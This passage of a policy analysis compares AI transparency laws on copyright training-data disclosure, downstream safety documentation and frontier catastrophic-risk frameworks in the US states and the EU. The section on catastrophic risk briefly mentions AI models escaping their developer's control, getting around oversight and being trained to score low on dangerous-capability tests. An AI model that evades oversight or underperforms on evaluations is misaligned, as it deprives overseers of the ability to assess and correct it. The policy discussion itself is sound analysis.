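Alsup held that training on the authors' books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works.

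The liability therefore arose from how Anthropic acquired and kept the books. Alsup found that it had kept pirated copies after deciding not to train on them again, and Anthropic has maintained that it used none of them for the models it released. If that is right, an accurate summary of those models' training data could have omitted the pirate libraries. A legislator who wants to expose this kind of copying has to make developers disclose what they acquired and kept, as well as what they trained on.

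The EU's 3% threshold could also let a developer leave out a collection it trained on. At 130,000 tokens per book, Books3 holds about 26 billion tokens. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text would not have to name Books3, because it would make up under 0.3% of that text.

Discovery is a slow and expensive substitute for a disclosure law. The authors needed a public clue before they could sue, and the public learned of the 2021 downloads only four years later. Courts also often keep much of the evidence confidential. Leaks have filled some of the gaps. For example, the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a New York Times investigation, based partly on recordings of internal meetings, which reported that Meta staff had discussed gathering copyrighted material even if it led to lawsuits. But most authors can't learn from leaks or lawsuits whether their own work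 was used.

### Lists of individual works

The most direct way to close the gap is to make developers list every copyrighted work in their training datasets. In April 2024, Adam Schiff introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, of all such works, according to Publishers Weekly's *Schiff Introduces Bill to Require Transparency in AI Training*.

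Schiff, now a senator, introduced a new version with John Curtis in February 2026. The U.S. Congress' *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, would require developers to file a notice with "a sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in the training data at least 30 days before releasing a model or using it commercially, even internally. The Register of Copyrights would put the notices in a public database. The bill covers only works registered with the Copyright Office, plus certain old sound recordings.

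In its resolution of 10 March, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament calls for a broader disclosure: an itemised list of all the protected content a developer used, wherever the training took place. It also suggests that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, could notify rightsholders. The resolution, which is not binding, passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026). In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission defends the existing template and promises only to explore whether rightsholders need "complementary mechanisms".

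A list has an advantage over any system of requests, because an author can find her work without first having to suspect a particular developer. It would also give publishers and collecting societies the information they need to negotiate licences for many works at once.

The usual objection to such a list is that it is impractical. SCL's *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI* comments that the Parliament's version "doesn't sound entirely realistic". But length alone is not much of an obstacle. If the 9 trillion tokens in the example came from pages of 1,000 tokens each, the list would have 9 billion entries. At 100 bytes each, they would take up 900 gigabytes, which a computer can search easily.

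Identifying the works is much harder. No complete register of copyrighted works exists, and a single web page may contain text and pictures by several people it does not name. Even books can be hard to identify, as the Bartz case shows. Alsup refused to let authors sue as a group over Books3, partly because its records made the books hard to identify. The parties reduced more than seven million files from the two pirate libraries to a list of about 480,000 works by removing duplicates and books without the necessary identifiers or registration.

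The CLEAR Act covers only registered works, which makes disclosure easier but leaves out most of what people post online. Legislators could instead require a list of web addresses, which crawlers can record automatically. That would help a news site or a blogger, but it would often fail to reveal a book that a stranger had uploaded under another name. Either kind of list would also show competitors what a developer had collected. The Parliament says that naming other people's content reveals no trade secret, but a developer's selection from billions of pages may be valuable even if each page is public.

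### A subpoena for rightsholders

The U.S. Congress' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, would instead let rightsholders ask a developer about their own works. A copyright owner would file a draft subpoena (an official order to hand over evidence) with the clerk of any federal district court, along with a sworn statement that she believes in good faith that the developer used her work. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge reviewing the owner's reasons. The developer would then have to provide copies of the material, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which of her works it had used.

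A copyright owner could ask only about her own works and could not pass on the records without permission, and a court could punish a request made in bad faith. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise. It could still argue fair use.

This comes close to what an author needs, which is a way to check whether a particular work was used in training, and it reveals little to competitors. The Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025) argues that copyright owners have no reliable way to confirm that a developer used their works. Mondaq's *New House Bill On AI Transparency Aims To Pull Back The Curtain* expects critics to cite the administrative burden, trade secrets and a possible chilling effect on AI development.

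The burden on developers could be considerable. An author needs only an honest suspicion to make a request, and almost any published author could have one, so a large developer might receive many thousands of requests. A searchable index would make most of them easy to answer, but the bill does not require developers to build one or even to keep their training records. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted research suggesting that many companies avoid documenting their training data, even internally, for fear of what they would find. The bill also does not specify how closely a text must match the author's work, or how the author could check a developer's answer that it found nothing. The ban on sharing records might make it harder for authors to discover that they have the same complaint.

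Like the CLEAR Act, the bill covers only material used in training. If a developer kept a pirated copy of a book but did not train on it, the author would not learn of the copy from the disclosures the bill requires.

Senators from both parties introduced the TRAIN Act in July 2025, and a bipartisan House version followed in January 2026. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports support from the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, but neither version had become law by late November 2026. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, both bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

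The White House wants the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and has asked Congress not to interfere. The bill is arguably compatible with this position, because a subpoena would not settle that question. But a subpoena would give rightsholders evidence for more lawsuits, which the administration may not welcome. Giella notes that the Justice Department filed a brief in September supporting OpenAI's defence in a copyright case.

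### A presumption that the developer used the work

Legislators can also shift the burden of proof to developers without making them hand over their data. A French bill, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), would do this in civil disputes. If any indication from an AI system's development, deployment or output made it plausible that the developer had used a protected work, the court would have to presume that it had, unless the developer proved otherwise. The rule would also apply to pending cases.

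One example of a clue in *IA et droit d'auteur* (Bouhadjera, 2026) is a model that reproduces passages from a book. The presumption would establish only that use occurred, and the judge would still decide whether it was legal. The presumption would not create an automatic right to payment.

Supporters say the bill modestly corrects an imbalance between artists and AI companies. Public Sénat's *Intelligence artificielle* quotes Laure Darcos, the senator behind the bill, who compares artists to David fighting Goliath when they have to prove their work was used. The bill followed talks in which the cultural sector and AI companies failed to reach a general agreement. According to CNews' *IA générative* (2026), supporters also hope the risk of lawsuits will lead developers to document their sources and negotiate licences.

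Opponents object that a developer cannot prove it did not use a work. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, predicts more litigation and damage to French AI companies. In Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, argues that showing a work is absent from billions of words would mean exposing trade secrets. He proposes a levy on the revenue of all AI companies operating in Europe, to support European creators. A levy would avoid the problem of proof, but authors would still not know who had used their work, and those who object to the use could not refuse it.

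The strength of the objection depends on what judges accept as proof. A developer that has kept its data can search for the book, and a court-appointed expert could run the search in confidence. The developer can defend itself if a competent search with no match is enough, but probably not if it must also rule out every translation and paraphrase. A developer that has deleted its data would struggle to defend itself under either standard, so in practice the presumption would push developers to keep records.

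The presumption may also do little for lesser-known authors. Models are most likely to reproduce famous texts that appear many times in the data, so a little-known novelist may have no clue to offer even if a model was trained on her book. The EU summary could help her. If it lists a website that hosted a pirated copy of her book, a French judge might well find it plausible that the developer used the book.

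The European Parliament's proposed presumption would instead apply when a developer has not fully met its disclosure duties, so a developer could avoid it by disclosing properly. That is fairer to careful developers and gives them a reason to comply. But it could be severe if developers also had to list every work, because a developer that missed a few items among billions would not have complied fully. The TRAIN Act's presumption is narrower because it applies only to the work in the subpoena that the developer failed to answer.

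The French Senate passed its bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. The Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, had already approved the principle and asked for changes, including one that limited the presumption to civil cases. A committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, approved the bill by 29 votes to 8 in June. Members of President Macron's party later filed about a hundred amendments, which the bill's supporters called obstruction. Burnod (2026), in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, reports that the committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. The next day the Assembly ran out of time before reaching the bill, and no date for a vote is certain.

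### The UK

In December 2024 the UK government consulted on letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, while requiring some disclosure. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led the House of Lords in repeatedly amending a data bill to require developers to publish information about the copyrighted works they used and how they had obtained them. Kidron argued that owners could not enforce their rights without this information. Ministers replied that it was too early to legislate on disclosure separately from the wider copyright questions, and the House of Commons removed the amendments each time.

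The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a duty on ministers instead of developers. It gave them nine months to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI, including what developers should disclose. By waiting, ministers can learn from the first EU summaries before choosing a design. But developers continue to train models in the meantime, and records of what they used may disappear.

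Disclosing that a developer copied a work would not be enough for every British claim, because the rightsholder may also need to know where the copying took place. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. The European Parliament wants to avoid this problem by applying EU copyright law to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it.

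## Drafting safety disclosures for users and businesses that build on a model

Outsiders can test a released product far more easily than they can trace its training data, so a product-safety law can concentrate on getting the information their tests miss to whoever can act on it. That may be someone other than the person at risk. Many people use AI through an app or service that another business has built on a developer's model, and a hospital or employer may have chosen the service for them. A warning from the developer then has to pass through both organisations to reach the patient or employee.

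### The EU's two sets of documents

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to prepare two sets of documents. The first is technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities receive only if they ask. The second goes to businesses that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that these businesses need to understand the model to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. Developers do not have to publish either set.

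The minimum contents are in two annexes to the Act, Annex XI for the authorities and the European Commission's *Annex XII* for businesses:

| Information | For the authorities, on request | For businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date and licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters (the numbers that training sets) | Yes | Yes |
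| Formats of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| What a business needs to integrate the model | Yes | Yes, including how it works with other software and hardware |
| Training data | Types, sources, amount, selection, cleaning and checks for bias | Types, sources and cleaning |
| Training methods and main design choices | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | Not listed |
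| Testing process and results | Yes | Not listed |

A business therefore gets something like a specification sheet, without the test results. But the information must also give the business a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes. The Act's wording can be read either way. A business could argue that it can't understand the limitations without seeing the test results, and the developer could reply that the annex doesn't mention test results and that the Act protects trade secrets.

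The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combined the two sets in one form. The final code, a voluntary way for developers to comply, kept that form.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Anyone can download and test an open model, which partly justifies the exemption, but the download does not include the developer's records of how the model failed.

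### Instructions for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires more from companies that supply high-risk systems. These systems include software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit, and AI in some products that already need independent safety approval, including many medical devices. The supplier must give instructions to the organisation using the system. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, how to interpret its output, and how people should oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people.

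These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that builds such a system on someone else's model will have to give its customers accuracy figures and warnings that the model's developer isn't clearly required to give the company. The company will have to run many of the tests itself, which is often sensible because it knows the intended use better than the developer does. But it can't pass on warnings that the developer hasn't given it.

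### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, covers companion chatbots, which experts can test but children and parents mostly won't. In the definition summarised by National Law Review (2026), these chatbots give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) pointed to high-profile incidents in which users had harmed or killed themselves. The law's duties fall on the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to Californians, whether or not it developed the underlying model. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027.

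An operator that allows children to use its service must write a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must describe the methods and summarise the results of any tests for physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. If the operator used only public benchmarks (standard tests), it must justify not running others. In all cases, the operator must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found and document those measures.

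The operator does not have to publish the assessment, but it must publish a child safety policy. The policy must describe at a high level how the chatbot prevents harm and responds when harm occurs, and how the operator checks ages and limits advertising. Parents can learn from the policy which safeguards exist, but not how often they fail.

Independent audits should show whether the operator does what the policy describes. The first is due by 1 January 2029, or before the operator first offers a chatbot if that is later. Further audits follow every two years, and before any substantial change that increases the risk to children. Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, though the operator may make them read these on its premises and forbid copying. The public gets a high-level summary. California's attorney general gets a fuller one and can obtain the report itself for cause,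 but must keep it confidential.

Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The American Innovators Network objected that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The exemption reduces those costs, but it leaves children who use smaller companies' chatbots without the protection of an audit until then.

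An injured child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for damages if a failure to provide certain safeguards caused the harm. The safeguards include a protocol for suicidal users, default time limits, and reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A family cannot sue under this law over a missing risk assessment or a misleading safety policy, but public prosecutors can seek penalties for either.

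The assessment could still matter in a family's lawsuit. If it identified the danger that later injured the child, the family's lawyers would want to see it. That gives operators a reason to fix what they find, but also to test less or write vaguely.

### Colorado's duties on developers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and other important services. It replaced a broader 2024 act that had not yet taken effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the EU's postponement and federal efforts to override state AI laws.

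From 1 January 2027, developers must tell each business that uses such a tool:

- its intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones
- the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- how to use and monitor it, and how a person should review its output

They must also give notice of significant updates within a reasonable time, which helps when a model changes but keeps the same name.

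The duty to disclose known limitations does not require developers to look for them. The 2024 act would have required developers to describe how they had evaluated a system before sale, but the new act does not. Developers also have a reason to describe intended uses narrowly, because the new act does not make them liable for discrimination that results from a use they did not intend, document or market.

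Colorado's draft rules from October would require a company that builds another developer's tool into its product to keep the original documentation, pass it on and add its own, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The company could rely on the documentation it received unless it actually knew of a material error or omission.

Colorado adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, but may not be able to enforce the act when it takes effect. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and xAI, which is also challenging California's training-data law, has sued over the act. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the act, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

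### The proposed federal law

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bipartisan US House bill, would make more of this information public. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to write disclosure rules within a year. The rules would cover models with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models that perform well at tasks posing significant risks. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

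The bill would require developers to publish a summary of their training data, the model's purposes and foreseen limitations, its version and past edits, and how they monitor and respond to incidents. They would also have to report results on standard benchmarks, including on medicine, loans and hiring if the model answers questions about them. This would give businesses results that the EU's Annex XII does not list. But developers could run the tests themselves, and the bill does not expressly require them to report failures they found in other ways.

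If one covered developer built its model on another's, it could link to the original disclosure and report only significant changes. This would avoid repetition, but any omission in the original disclosure would carry over to the new one.

Don Beyer, the bill's lead sponsor, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) that developers should not have to give away their "secret sauce". Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, objected in the same article that the bill would do more to create lawsuits than transparency. LegiScan's *US HB8094* (2026) still listed the bill as being in committee at the end of August. Like the copyright bills, it will lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass it.

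### A medical chatbot on someone else's model

Suppose a small company builds a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. It pays for access to a large developer's model, adds a database of drug leaflets, and sells the service to hospitals in the EU and Colorado.

Under EU law, the developer must tell the company which tasks the model is meant for, whether the acceptable-use policy allows medical advice, and how much text the model can take in at once. The company also learns the broad types and sources of the training data. It may learn that the data include medical journals, but probably not which ones or how old they are.

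Colorado's law would also require developers to disclose known limitations and give notice of updates, but the company probably won't benefit. Except in employment decisions, the act exempts hospitals covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, and contractors when they provide services to those hospitals. It also exempts medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration. In any case, answering a question about a medicine is not usually a decision about access to care. In Colorado, the company would have to rely on its contract and whatever the developer chose to publish.

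The company can also test the chatbot. If pharmacists write 2,000 typical questions and find 40 wrong answers, the error rate is about 2%, give or take roughly 0.6 percentage points. The company can compare results by language or type of drug, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model. New questions are better than published exam questions because the developer may have trained the model on the published ones, which would inflate its score.

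With these tests, the information asymmetry is much smaller than in copyright. The evidence is in the answers, so anyone with access can collect more of it, and a hospital can repeat the tests before it buys. On this particular task, the company may even know more than the developer, which has not seen the company's leaflets or its patients' questions.

Rare failures are harder to find. Suppose the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 2,000 questions has about an 18% chance of revealing this (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). If the service handles a million conversations a year, about 100 patients will get such an answer. A developer whose model handles 50 million similar conversations across all its customers would have about 5,000 cases in its logs. The developer might not be allowed to read them all, but it would probably receive some complaints.

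The company has no clear right to see those complaints or the developer's internal test results. The developer may also know of a failure that it has only partly fixed. For example, it may have corrected the answers to the questions users complained about but not the underlying confusion, in which case the chatbot would pass the most obvious tests.

Even a brief warning could make dangerous errors much easier to find. Suppose a company's chatbot gives dangerous answers only in conversations about two drugs with similar names. These make up one conversation in 200, and the chatbot gets one in 50 of them wrong. If the model's developer disclosed this, the company could ask 200 questions about the two drugs and have about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one wrong answer. It could then block such questions or send them to a pharmacist. But the company has no similarly easy way to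 check whether the developer has left out a warning.

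## Drafting catastrophic-risk disclosures for frontier developers

Legislators who want developers to limit catastrophic risk have no agreed test to write into a law, because catastrophes that have not happened cannot be counted the way a hospital can count a chatbot's wrong answers. California, New York and Illinois therefore require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. The EU also lets developers write their own rules, but it specifies more of what the rules must achieve and receives most of the evidence in confidence.

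### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, who used empirical research, historical case studies and modelling to develop a policy for the most capable models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Their final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, appeared in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that the report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. The following month Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, wrote the report's findings into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

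SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. It does not ban the release of any model, and, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained, it does not prescribe particular standards.

New York took a similar path. An early version of its RAISE Act required the largest developers to have a written safety protocol before releasing a model. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's.

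Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as largely modelled on the other two laws, with independent audits added. Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide.

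Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign must still show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

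### Who has to disclose

The three state laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, but large developers must include much more in theirs.

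The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, and it applies regardless of the company's revenue. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the rules are meant for the most advanced models of their time and others with an equivalent impact, and the compute threshold is an initial way of identifying them.

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about

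6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which puts it well inside the EU's rules and well outside the three states'. The state laws also count later training. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on further rounds, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger. If engineers learn to get the same abilities from a quarter of the operations, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations using only 5 × 10²⁵, and owe the states no disclosures. The text of California's law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, but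 it can't change them itself.

The revenue threshold leaves a different gap. The legislature wanted to spare companies behind the frontier, but a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train one of the world's most capable models while it has hardly any customers. It would have to tell the public which languages the model supports, but not whether it had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

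The states also define the risk narrowly. It covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the total damage would be $2 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

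The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader. Under the safety chapter, every developer must assess four risks: weapons of the same kinds, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

### What a safety framework must contain

California requires a large developer's framework to describe how it approaches ten matters:

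1. adopting national, international and industry standards
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards according to the results
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside assessors
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
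7. protecting unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that the company carries all this out
10. managing the risks of internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

Illinois copied the list. New York kept the ten matters but changed the verb, so under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of them. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a promise to use outside assessors "where appropriate" arguably describes an approach but would be hard to call a detailed account. None of the three laws specifies where a threshold should be, which tests to run, or whether a developer must use outside assessors.

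The EU's safety chapter gives developers less freedom. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. In its framework, the developer must divide each of the four main risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also state which safeguards each tier requires and explain why they keep the risk acceptable, with a margin for error in case the tests understate what the model can do.

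The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The state laws have no equivalent requirement. If an agency learns in January that a developer expects to pass a biological-weapons tier by autumn, it has time to find biologists who can interpret the test results.

The biggest difference is a rule about conduct. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding, and restrict or withdraw the model where necessary.

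A company that operates on both sides of the Atlantic can probably cover most of this with one document. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published a sample framework based mainly on the EU chapter, with suggested wording and blanks to fill in. This is convenient for a newcomer, but a company could easily copy the wording without doing what it describes.

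### What developers must report about each model

In the three states, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report covers seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

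A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The laws set no length or level of detail for these summaries. Developers can put everything in a system card, the technical document that many of them already issue with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe, as far as is safe, what they removed and why.

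Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare many reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frameworks only from 1 January 2028 but sets no such delay for transparency reports. Throughout 2027, Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarize assessments made under a framework it does not yet require. In practice they will use the framework they wrote for California.

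In the EU, the main document is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version. In the report, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. It must also give all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, compare the risks with and without safeguards, and describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, a developer generally has to update the report at least every six months.

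The developer must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, the developer can't pick flattering ones. But if 10% of cases were scored wrongly, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of those cases (1 − 0.9⁵), while 50 samples would have a 99.5% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need to do so to check the scoring reliably.

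The public in Europe may see much less, because signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, with sensitive details removed. The developer is the first to judge what is necessary.

In California, by contrast, anyone can read the framework and the transparency report, but the state does not routinely receive a fuller version of either. It does receive, in confidence, reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from internal use. New York and Illinois receive these too, along with a statement of who owns the company. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also allows the state's new office within its Department of Financial Services to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the office could ask for more without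 a new act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Over 10²⁵ operations, or equivalent impact |
| Revenue threshold for a framework | $500 million | Same | Same | None |
| Framework | Approach to ten matters | Detailed account of the same ten | Same as California | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each, reasons why the risk is acceptable, forecasts |
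| Report on each model | Basic facts; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Full justification, relevant test results and samples |
| Public sees | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Summaries, where necessary |
| Authority receives | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Same, plus ownership statement | Same as New York | Unredacted framework and Model Report, and incident reports |
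| Duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026, or 2027 for older models |

### A standard that developers write for themselves

The state laws turn a company's own policy into a legal duty. Suppose a large developer worries that its next model could help people make a dangerous virus. It designs a test in which volunteers with no training in biology try to write a workable plan for making one, some with the model and some without. In its framework, the company promises that if the model raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, it will not release the model until safeguards block at least 99% of dangerous requests in testing.

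Once the developer publishes the framework, the law requires the developer to follow it. In the developer's test, 10% of volunteers succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it, a difference of 25 points. The safeguards block 96% of dangerous requests, so 4% get through instead of the promised 1%, and the developer must wait under its own rules.

If the company releases the model anyway, it has broken the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. An honest transparency report might reveal the breach, since it has to summarise the results. Writing that the safeguards had met the company's standard would be a second violation, because large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. But a very short report, saying only that the company had assessed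 biological risks and applied safeguards, could be honest without mentioning the 96%, and someone inside the company or an auditor would then have to notice the breach.

Suppose a competitor gets the same results with an equally capable model, but its framework sets the threshold at 40 points. It can release the model with no special safeguards and still keep its promise. A third company's framework might say only that it sets thresholds case by case and applies the safeguards it considers appropriate. California could argue that this framework is too vague to describe an approach, but would have no ground to object that it was unsafe.

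The first company could also change its promise before the release by raising its threshold from 20 points to 30. This is a material change, so it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The laws do not define an adequate justification, so "A competitor has already released a similar model" might be enough. As the three laws are worded, the company could change the rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. However, the transparency report would be due on the Tuesday and might reveal the change. A legislator could close this gap by requiring developers to publish any change before they rely on it.

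The mechanism therefore detects only broken promises, not weak ones. It may even encourage weak promises, because the company with exact figures is the only one of the three that can clearly violate its framework, and its lawyers will recognize that risk. However, publication lets journalists, researchers and customers compare the three frameworks and ask why one threshold is twice another. The resulting pressure is uncertain, particularly since customers gain little from a supplier's caution about viruses.

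Annual audits in Illinois will make it harder for developers to hide broken promises, but auditors will check whether a developer met the law's requirements, including whether it followed its own framework. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to the company with the 40-point threshold.

The EU can, in principle, object to a weak promise. The third company's framework would fail because it has no measurable tiers. The second company would have to justify 40 points to the AI Office, which could disagree. It would also have to keep its framework at the state of the art, assess it at least once a year, explain every change in a log and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. But the developer still sets the tiers, and the chapter sets no limit on how much help with a virus is acceptable. An official who wants to reject 40 points needs the expertise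 to explain why 20 is right. If the AI Office lacks that expertise, the EU's stricter rule will work much as California's does, except that fewer outsiders will be able to see the figures.

### Whether disclosure is the right first step

When legislators know little about a technology, they can easily write the wrong rule. If California had banned any model that scored above a set mark on a biology exam, developers might have trained models to do badly on it, or within a year the exam might have stopped measuring anything dangerous. A disclosure law makes each developer show what it does, and the legislature can later require whatever seems to work. Samwald and colleagues, who imposed more on developers, also accept that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge".

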